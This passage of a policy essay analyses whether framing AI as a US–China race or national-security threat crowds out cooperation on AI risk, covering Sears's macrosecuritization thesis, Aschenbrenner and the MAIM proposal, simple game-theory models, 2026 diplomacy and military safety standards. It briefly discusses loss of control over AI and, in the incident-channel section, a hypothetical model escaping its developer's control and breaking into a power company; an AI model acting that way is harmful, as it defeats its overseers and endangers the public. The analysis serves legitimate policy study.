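Evidence for military competition is also strong. CSET's study of contracts shows that the Chinese military is buying AI, and the Pentagon has greatly increased its own AI spending. A permanent victory is hard to picture here too, unless AI gives one side an advantage that the other cannot copy or counter.

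China's government competes most openly over diffusion. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. One speaker at the Davos discussion said that whoever got real value from AI quickly would win, and that China meant to do so. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, writes that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, and attributes the direction of Chinese development to both industry constraints and government policy. The Trump administration also competes over diffusion, but it mostly wants other countries to run on American technology, while China's plan concentrates on use at home.

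On AGI, even the American government has acted inconsistently. Biden's officials tried to keep China from reaching it first, while Trump's have repeatedly loosened chip controls. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's decision to allow conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

Much of the confusion comes from treating evidence of one kind of race as evidence of another. DeepSeek's R1 was good evidence that Chinese companies could compete with American ones at lower cost, but much weaker evidence that Beijing wanted to reach AGI first. The distinction matters because different races justify different risks. Commercial or military rivalry could be a reason to subsidise research, buy better equipment or restrict some exports, but it doesn't justify risking the loss of control over AI for a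 few months' lead. To justify that risk, one would have to believe that China is close behind in a race to AGI, that the winner's lead would be permanent, and that coming second would be worse than losing control of AI.

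## Does treating AI as a threat to the nation crowd out treating it as a threat to humanity?

It can, and something similar happened with the atomic bomb in 1946. Many scientists and politicians thought the bomb endangered everyone, but the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other too much to agree on a way to control it. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that great powers usually fail to act on dangers to humanity when their leaders see them mainly as contests with a rival. His evidence is thin for such a general claim. Two of the best-known strategies for superintelligence also start from national security but reach nearly opposite conclusions about racing to build it.

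### Security on behalf of everyone

Early work on securitization mostly studied states and nations that treat each other as threats. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain this focus by noting that groups of that size easily come to see each other as dangerous, while someone who claims to defend the whole world has trouble finding an audience. They proposed the term macrosecuritization for securitization on a larger scale. The Cold War is the standard example. American leaders said they were defending the free world, Soviet leaders said they were defending socialism, and their allies fitted local quarrels into the larger conflict.

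A macrosecuritization doesn't have to include all of humanity, and it can make a conflict worse. Sears was interested in appeals on behalf of everyone. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reprints the abstract of his dissertation on why states keep failing to take extraordinary action against dangers that could end civilisation. No world government can speak for humanity, so the great powers decide. Their leaders hear either that the danger threatens everyone and states should restrain themselves together, or that the danger is a rival gaining the advantage.

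According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear a rival more than the common danger. Sears thought three things decided which fear was stronger: how stable the balance of power was, how much domestic influence the advocates of each view had, and what leaders believed.

Sears examined ten cases and counted four as at least partial successes: limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, the ban on biological weapons, the response to warnings about nuclear winter, and the protection of the ozone layer. The six failures were international control of atomic energy, global warming, the later campaign over a "climate emergency", prohibition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss, and AI.

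### The bomb in 1946

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee thought inspectors couldn't reliably tell a peaceful national programme from a military one. Under its plan, only the authority could legally do dangerous work, so the existence of a national plant doing such work would be a warning.

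In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations, telling delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He had added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls afterward.

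Each plan left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have admitted foreign inspectors while the Americans still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building a bomb. In July 1946, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. A UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

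*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarizes a 2026 journal article that builds on Sears's work. It describes President Truman as only half persuaded that international control was necessary and says Stalin apparently never considered it, which fits Sears's account. But even if both leaders had sincerely feared for humanity, they would still have had to decide who disarmed first, and neither could check what the other was doing. These unsolved practical problems, and not just the national-security narrative, helped prevent international control.

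### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was severely depleted each spring, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs almost entirely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

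The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, during the Cold War, so rivalry alone doesn't prevent cooperation. But military leaders didn't expect CFCs to win a war. A country that secretly kept using them would have had cheaper refrigerators but no power over its neighbours, while a country that secretly built atomic bombs in 1946 could have threatened everyone else. Cooperation was also easier because a few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes.

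Whether anyone securitized the ozone layer is also debatable. Governments used treaties, trade rules and gradual deadlines, which looks more like riskification, Corry's term for long-term precaution. The most advanced AI resembles CFCs in that a small number of companies produce it, but its military uses make it more like the atomic bomb.

### What ten cases can show

By Sears's definition, macrosecuritization fails when someone with standing warns of a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way to survive it, but states don't respond well enough to reduce or neutralise the danger and keep humanity secure. Under this definition, failure always leaves humanity in danger, but the claim that national-security narratives cause failure is a historical one and could be wrong.

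The definition is also hard to apply, because a response can reduce a danger without making anyone secure. In the tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), Belfield, a colleague at Cambridge, doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, whereas Sears counted two of his nuclear cases as successes.

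Ten cases could be enough if the national-security narrative prevailed in all six failures and in none of the four successes. There are 210 ways to choose six cases out of ten, so a perfect match would occur by chance only once in 210 tries. But this assumes that the cases are unrelated and that whoever judged the narratives didn't know the outcomes. Four of the cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so there are only six separate subjects. And anyone who studies the 1946 talks knows how they ended, and may be tempted to conclude that the losing argument was always weaker.

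Military value could also explain the pattern. If a technology offers a large military advantage, leaders will both talk about rivals and refuse to give it up, whatever words the scientists use. The failures on climate and biodiversity fit the thesis less well, because they probably resulted more from the cost of changing how people produce energy and food than from fear of a foreign power.

The cases show that great powers can sometimes agree on a common danger while they remain rivals, but not that Truman and Stalin would have reached an agreement if they had heard more about the threat to humanity and less about the threat they posed to each other. The evidence on AI is weaker still because Sears completed his dissertation before the Bletchley summit and most of the recent diplomacy.

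### Two strategies for superintelligence

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and predicts superintelligence by the end of the decade and some form of American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war while losing 292 soldiers. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because automated researchers would get through decades of weapons development in that time. He thinks the leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

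He also takes the danger to humanity seriously, but his answer is again an American lead. A country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could delay for six months to make sure its systems were under control. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a state that broke the agreement could gain a permanent advantage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues just as openly that national security is the most effective way to look at AI's dangers, but it rejects a race for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI.

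Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing toward superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it loses control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keeps control, which lets it dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. They could escalate from spying to secretly corrupting the training process, then to open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally to bombing them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, and that governments could make it safer by agreeing on inspections and building data centres far from cities.

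| | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The United States and the "free world" | States' survival and, in places, "human security" |
| Threat | China getting superintelligence first | A rival's bid for dominance, terrorists using AI, and loss of control |
| Remedy | A lead of a year or two, tighter security at the laboratories, and a government project | Mutual threats of sabotage, tracking of AI chips, and a stronger economy and military |
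| Audience | AI researchers first, then the American government | Governments and their security officials |

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the crowding-out problem, warning that officials who think losing to a rival is the worst outcome might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is meant to keep states from taking such risks by making a race pointless.

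*Against racing to AGI* accepts that MAIM differs from racing, since both sides slow down, but objects that it could lead to war. If laboratories learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, the only way left to threaten them would be a missile strike. Racing and MAIM therefore have quite different dangers, even though both are justified by national security, and Sears's division into two narratives would hide this difference.

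### The case against Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's critics have used Sears's thesis against him. By one count, he writes "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. His argument has the same emphasis, though a word count alone proves little. Critics say he makes a race more likely by calling it unavoidable.

Critics also doubt that a government would give up any of its lead for safety after being told that the nation's survival depended on staying ahead. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany's defeat. They add that Aschenbrenner gives little attention to a pause. In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he describes calls for an indefinite one as "clearly not the way". If superintelligence is as expensive as he expects, it might take much longer to arrive without the national effort he calls for, which would leave more time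 for an agreement.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that the critics' thesis is partly true by definition. That objection works against anyone who treats the word "failure" as proof of what caused it, but it doesn't refute the historical claim. Defenders also say that nobody has shown how to get governments to treat AI as a threat to humanity. Critics answer that this should be easier for AI than for climate change, because a moratorium would directly affect few people and several AI companies have publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction. The comparison is fair about how disruptive stopping would be, but it leaves out the military advantage that a state might give up, which matters most if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence.

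A more practical reply is that security officials may be the only people who can persuade a Republican administration to act. This early form of the policy-leverage defence is a good reason to talk to those officials, but a weaker reason to tell them that China is the main danger. Hendrycks and colleagues tell much the same audience that a race would be self-defeating. Governments can also test models, set standards and make companies liable for harm through ordinary politics, without securitizing AI on behalf of either the nation or humanity.

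Aschenbrenner's best argument, which doesn't depend on Sears, is that a lead would make everyone safer if researchers could solve the problem of controlling superintelligence with a few extra months and no treaty could provide them. But he has to be right about both conditions, and the government would have to be willing to use the time.

### A prophecy that might fulfil itself

A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that people who confidently predict a leading role for security agencies in AI help to bring it about. He was objecting to the assumption, shared by *Superintelligence Strategy* and Aschenbrenner's essay, that this role was inevitable. In his account, AI companies, defence contractors and safety advocates each have something to gain from the prediction. Other organisations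 hear it and rewrite their proposals in security terms to avoid being left out. Funding and staff follow, until few people ask whether the shift is a good idea.

Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean any shift of AI development or decisions from civilian to national-security control, whether or not anyone claims that survival is at stake. In early 2025 he saw little of it. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and there was no sign that it was hiring leading researchers or buying huge numbers of chips. When President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht thought China's government was about as involved in AI as it was in car manufacturing, and much less involved than it was in weapons.

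He also thought the incentives discouraged a government takeover. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to leave them alone. Guo and Zhang found a similar outlook in the American policy texts they studied, which mostly relied on assessment and market-based regulation to address AI's dangers.

Much of Leicht's evidence has held up. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found substantial support for those about technology and infrastructure. The political changes Aschenbrenner expected had mostly not happened, or policy had moved the other way, as when Washington loosened export controls. He forecast the government project for 2027 or 2028, so it could still happen.

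Trump's order of June 2026 is the best evidence against Leicht, because it gave the National Security Agency a central role. But the order's reviews are voluntary, and the government hasn't taken over any AI laboratory. The Chinese state's stake in DeepSeek is weaker evidence, since state ownership is common in Chinese car-making too. By Leicht's definition, AI is more securitized than it was when he wrote, but far less than Aschenbrenner predicted.

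Showing that the predictions caused the change is harder. The June order came soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos, and officials worried about that model might have turned to the National Security Agency even if nobody had written about a coming takeover. The 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme is a more plausible example of the predictions' influence, though nobody has shown that it came from Aschenbrenner's essay. Drafts that cited forecasts instead of test results would be good evidence for Leicht's argument.

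His warning about reversibility is probably more important. Once work is secret, outside experts can't check the government's claims, and companies with defence contracts have a reason to keep it secret. Max similarly argues that a government that moves advanced AI into classified programmes gains control over what everyone else hears about it.

### Can the two framings coexist?

Politicians often describe AI as a threat to both the nation and humanity. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes American warnings that AI could threaten "humanity as a whole" alongside concerns about national security. The two threats also overlap, because a nation can't survive the end of humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that states undermine their own survival when they ignore humanity's survival in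 nuclear policy.

Speaking for humanity has its own dangers. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that someone has to decide what "humanity" needs, and that powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. They also question Sears's assumption that ideas about security developed for nations will work for the whole planet, since those ideas tend to divide people into friends and enemies. An American-led effort to stop every other country from building superintelligence could be described as protecting either the nation or humanity.

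Leaders' beliefs about AI probably matter more than whether they call it a threat to the nation or to humanity. If they think any superintelligence would escape control, whoever built it, national interest alone is a reason to stop. If they think the first country to build it will keep control and gain a lasting advantage, the two framings call for different policies, and stronger institutions support the national one.

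Belfield suggests the limits on missile defence as a case that Sears left out. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves largely open to each other's missiles, because a good defence might have tempted one side to strike first. Both acted out of national interest, and the treaty made nuclear war less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a model for MAIM. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against missiles from smaller states.

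## Did the race framing prevent US–China cooperation on AI risk?

The race framing probably did not prevent cooperation on its own. The case that it prevented talks is weak, because American officials were already talking about an AI race when the two governments began to discuss AI risk, and in September 2026 the governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. It is more plausible that the framing prevented limits on what either country builds. The governments have not agreed to any binding limit, and Trump has given American leadership as a reason not to add guardrails.

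The charge against the race framing is that when politicians describe AI as a race one side will win, each government becomes less confident that the other would respect a limit, so both push ahead instead of agreeing to hold back. Whether this is right depends heavily on what a government could gain by racing while the other held back.

### How lost trust can start a race

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to restrain their most powerful AI or race to build it, without knowing the other's choice. If both restrain, each gets 4 (higher is better), and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint here because the winner still risks a disaster.

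If the other side restrains with probability *p*, then on average restraining is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A government should restrain only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* is above 2/3.

In this example of what game theorists call an assurance game, both governments show restraint if each thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will. If a year of speeches about winning lowers that estimate to 60%, both race, and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. Distrust also reinforces itself, because each government knows the other is making the same calculation.

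Now suppose that racing alone yields 5, perhaps because the winner gains a permanent advantage. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than 4*p* because *p* can't be greater than 1.

| Chance that the other side restrains | Value of restraining | Value of racing if racing alone pays 3 | Value of racing if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
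| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, friendlier speeches would not prevent a race, because each government would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. The payoffs would have to change. Suppose inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a country that raced alone, and the penalty for being caught was 4. The expected penalty would be 2, which would lower the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3. This would turn the game back into the assurance game, in which each government would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

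Critics and defenders of race framing often disagree about which of these games the two countries are playing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended replacing the race framing with one that encourages collaboration, which helps most if trust can change what governments do. Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty because a country that broke it could gain a permanent advantage, which is prisoner's dilemma reasoning. Both sides could accept that race talk destroys trust and still disagree about whether losing that trust matters. Hendrycks and colleagues propose changing the payoffs by having rivals threaten to sabotage any country that races alone.

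The race story can also change which game leaders think they are in, because they act on the payoffs they believe in. If executives persuade a president that the first country to build superintelligence will stay ahead forever, the president may value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Even a rise to 3.5 would increase the trust needed for restraint from 67% to 80%.

Fear of an accident has the opposite effect. If leaders come to think that a race between the two countries is worth only 1 to each, while racing alone is still worth 3, then a 50% chance that the other side will hold back is enough to justify restraint. A frightening new AI model could therefore make restraint more attractive even if the two governments trusted each other no more than before.

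These games are very simple, and much of what diplomats discuss doesn't involve restraint. A government gives up little by warning a rival about a dangerous malfunction, and might do so in either game. Agreements of this kind therefore don't show that the two countries could agree to slow down.

### Contact before 2026

Unofficial talks began in 2019, when the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a dialogue on AI and security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. Chinese and Western scientists also met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Experts from both countries could agree on fairly specific limits, but they had no power to commit their governments.

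In October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for testing and human control, and objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. Two weeks later, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the Bletchley summit that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI. China signed the summit's declaration but did not join other governments and companies in a narrower agreement on testing new models.

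Biden and Xi met in California later that month and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

The United States and China still cooperated in less demanding ways. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful, but it probably required neither government to give up much, since neither seems to have wanted to hand that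 decision to a machine. It also included no way to check compliance.

In 2025 the American government moved away from international agreements on AI. It refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China signed. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, said in Paris that worsening relations between the two countries were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks. Critics of the race framing make a similar charge, but she blamed the relationship as a whole and not just talk of a race.

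That July, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's accompanying action plan called for risk testing, emergency responses and sharing information about threats, but it did not propose to limit how powerful either country's models could be. In September an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI governance.

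### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* describes economic stability as a main goal for both sides, and reports that Xi proposed a relationship of "constructive" strategic stability. The White House's summary of the visit covered trade, investment and regional security. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) attributes an agreement to improve communication about AI risks to the May meeting and the next one combined, but the firm arrangements came in September.

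American officials did not drop the race framing before those arrangements. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he went further, saying that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). That is a securitizing move by almost any definition. Eight days later he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*).

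On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to discuss trade and AI. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI part as the first dialogue on the subject within the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Race framing didn't stop the governments from talking, since Bessent discussed AI risk with Chinese officials twelve days after saying that nothing else would matter if China won.

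At a summit in Washington that began on 24 September, Xi told Trump that their countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). China's official account added that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The governments agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

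The two governments described the deal in separate statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said both leaders had agreed on the term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This difference in naming is minor, but differences in terminology matter more for the incident channel, which can only work if both sides mean the same thing by "incident".

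By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. For example, if a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and broke into an American power company, U.S. officials would have to decide quickly whether to believe Beijing's message that it was an accident. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information.

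On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing. A shared test would be a modest step toward limits, because governments can't easily agree to hold back dangerous models until they agree on how to recognise them.

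Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global AI regulation and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but Bessent described the agreement in two ways. In an interview quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Some ships' guns already fire automatically at incoming missiles. The first wording might forbid AI from controlling such weapons, while the second probably would not.

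The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. As of early December, they had agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. They had not announced any binding agreement, inspections or limits on how powerful AI may become.

### Was it the race framing, or something else?

US–China diplomacy on AI has mostly advanced and stalled along with diplomacy on other subjects. If talk of an AI race were the main obstacle, AI diplomacy should have struggled even when other talks were going well. In August 2022, China suspended talks on climate, drug trafficking and military matters after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi restored the military and drug-trafficking talks in November 2023, at the same meeting where they agreed to talk about AI. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control and blamed American arms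 sales to Taiwan. At the September 2026 summit that created the AI channel, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reports.

Disputes over Taiwan can therefore halt cooperation on subjects unrelated to an AI race, but they don't always do so. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* notes that Taiwan reportedly featured prominently in the private talks in Beijing but was missing from the American summary. Xi raised it again in Shenzhen, telling Trump to "do right thing", according to a headline in *APEC live* (2026). The two governments still set up the AI dialogue four months after the Beijing talks and reached their agreement on military AI in Shenzhen.

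Trade relations partly explain the timing of the AI talks. The talks began within the trade consultations, led by a treasury secretary and a vice premier who had already negotiated over tariffs, and a trade truce made such meetings easier. Better trade relations may have been necessary for AI talks, but they were not enough, since the two sides had held seven rounds of trade consultations without an AI dialogue before the eighth in September.

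Chip controls are harder to separate from race framing. The Chinese delegation in Geneva complained about the controls themselves, which would have hurt Chinese companies just as much if no American had called AI a race. Critics can reply that the framing made the controls easier to adopt, which would make it an indirect cause. They would need evidence that officials would have chosen weaker controls without it, because concern about Chinese weapons could have been enough to produce the same policy.

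The November agreement on military AI, reached three days after new chip restrictions, shows that such restrictions don't prevent every kind of cooperation, though they may make larger agreements harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the strains on the relationship, along with an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington.

China's own diplomacy has contributed to the problem by tying safety to access to technology. Xi's 2023 initiative and Li's 2025 speech both combined calls for safer AI with objections to excluding China. Chinese officials called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Linking the two is reasonable from China's point of view, since a country that accepted limits while its rival withheld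 chips might fall permanently behind. But it makes agreement harder, because American officials who might share a safety test with China may be unwilling to supply advanced chips in return for its cooperation.

Another explanation is that neither government much wanted to cooperate before 2026. Several of Trump's officials doubted in 2025 that AGI was close, so they had little reason to negotiate over its dangers. By September 2026 the warnings were harder to ignore. ABC News reports that an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest over safety and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a precautionary slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's development, writing that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness". The day before the summit, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-hosting company Hugging Face briefed the UN Security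 Council on AI's risks.

Growing fear fits the timing better than a change in framing does, because officials were still using the race framing when the talks began. In the assurance game, growing fear lowers the value of a race between both countries, which makes restraint worthwhile at a lower level of trust. The race framing may have been part of the reason officials had ignored the danger for so long, but doubts about AGI and a general dislike of regulation could have produced the same neglect.

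Trump's own explanation is the best direct evidence for the critics. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Xi was asking for safeguards at the time. But Trump's administration also opposes many AI rules at home, and in Shenzhen he objected to global regulation, saying it could hamper innovation. If he would have refused anyway, the race gave him an argument but didn't change the outcome. It is also unclear what Xi would have accepted. Calling for human control commits China to very little. An offer to let inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence that a deal was available.

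### Foreclosed or delayed?

The record so far looks more like a delay in cooperation than the permanent end that critics of race framing sometimes imply. More than two years passed between the Geneva talks and the New York dialogue, and the two governments agreed to set up their incident channel 14 months after China's 2025 action plan proposed sharing information about AI threats. Such a channel wasn't technically difficult, since Washington and Moscow had set up a crisis hotline in 1963. If the race framing caused even part of this delay, the harm could be serious, because AI became far more capable in the meantime.

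To show that the race framing foreclosed cooperation, a critic would need to find a specific agreement that both governments could have accepted at the time but can no longer make, and no public document shows one. Internal papers might show, for example, that Chinese negotiators had permission to accept inspections in 2024 and that American officials refused because they expected to win the race. The critic would also have to explain why the same offer would no longer work. Developers might since have published the weights of a dangerous model, which no treaty could recall, or a government might have moved its training to secret military sites that inspectors couldn't find.

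The minutes of failed talks would help distinguish between the other explanations. If American officials rejected limits because they couldn't verify them, the problem was closer to the prisoner's dilemma, and better inspection technology would have helped more than a change in rhetoric. If they thought verification was possible but assumed China would cheat because it was bent on winning, the critics would have a much stronger case. Chinese records matter just as much, since Chinese officials might have distrusted any American offer while chip controls remained in force, regardless of American rhetoric.

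The next few months could also provide some evidence, because Ng reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and the AI dialogue stops too, the dialogue probably depended more on trade than on any shared view of AI's dangers. If the dialogue continues through a trade dispute, and the two governments agree on what counts as an incident while still promising their publics that they will win, it will be hard to argue that race framing prevents this kind of cooperation. It will remain uncertain whether race framing prevents agreement on limits until one government offers to give something up.

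## Did the security framing speed military use of AI and weaken regulation at home?

The security framing gave AI companies a respectable reason to take military work and gave people who already disliked regulation a useful argument against it. It is harder to show that, without this framing, the military would have adopted AI more slowly or domestic regulation would have been stronger. The Pentagon was buying AI before most officials spoke of a race with China, and President Trump's administration opposes regulation in many fields that have little to do with China.

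### How much risk is acceptable?

The most detailed argument that the security framing sped up military use of AI concerns safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race to replace established military safety standards with looser ones.

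Before engineers can call a system safe, someone has to decide how much risk people will accept (the risk tolerance). A risk threshold is the level above which someone must act to reduce a risk rather than accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West take these ideas from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose anyone to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought engineers should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept.

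Under MIL-STD-882, the American military's standard for system safety, engineers list the ways a system could do harm and rate each hazard by its severity and probability. They rate a possible death as "catastrophic". If such an accident is likely to happen at some point in the system's life, the risk is "high". If it is so unlikely that they can assume it will never happen, the risk is "medium". They then try to design the hazard out of the system or, failing that, add safeguards, warnings and training. An official must formally accept the remaining risk before anyone uses the system, and greater risks need a more senior official.

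Some civilian industries express thresholds as failure rates. One common threshold allows a safety device to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. To be 95% confident that a device meets this limit, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure, because a device that fails once in 1,000 times would pass that many trials only about 5% of the time. The trials also have to resemble the real task. A language model's score on a general reasoning test can't be used to predict how often it would mistake a school bus for a military truck.

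Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but dropped this discipline. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Engineers use it to show that the system meets a threshold they have already been given. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead used safety cases to help set the target. Other proposals call for a case that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without quantifying catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. This leaves the companies to decide how much danger soldiers and civilians should face, which Starr thought was not a technologist's job.

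Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. They say it assessed models' general capabilities when it should have studied the hazards of particular uses. The Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and published little about the new unit's testing methods.

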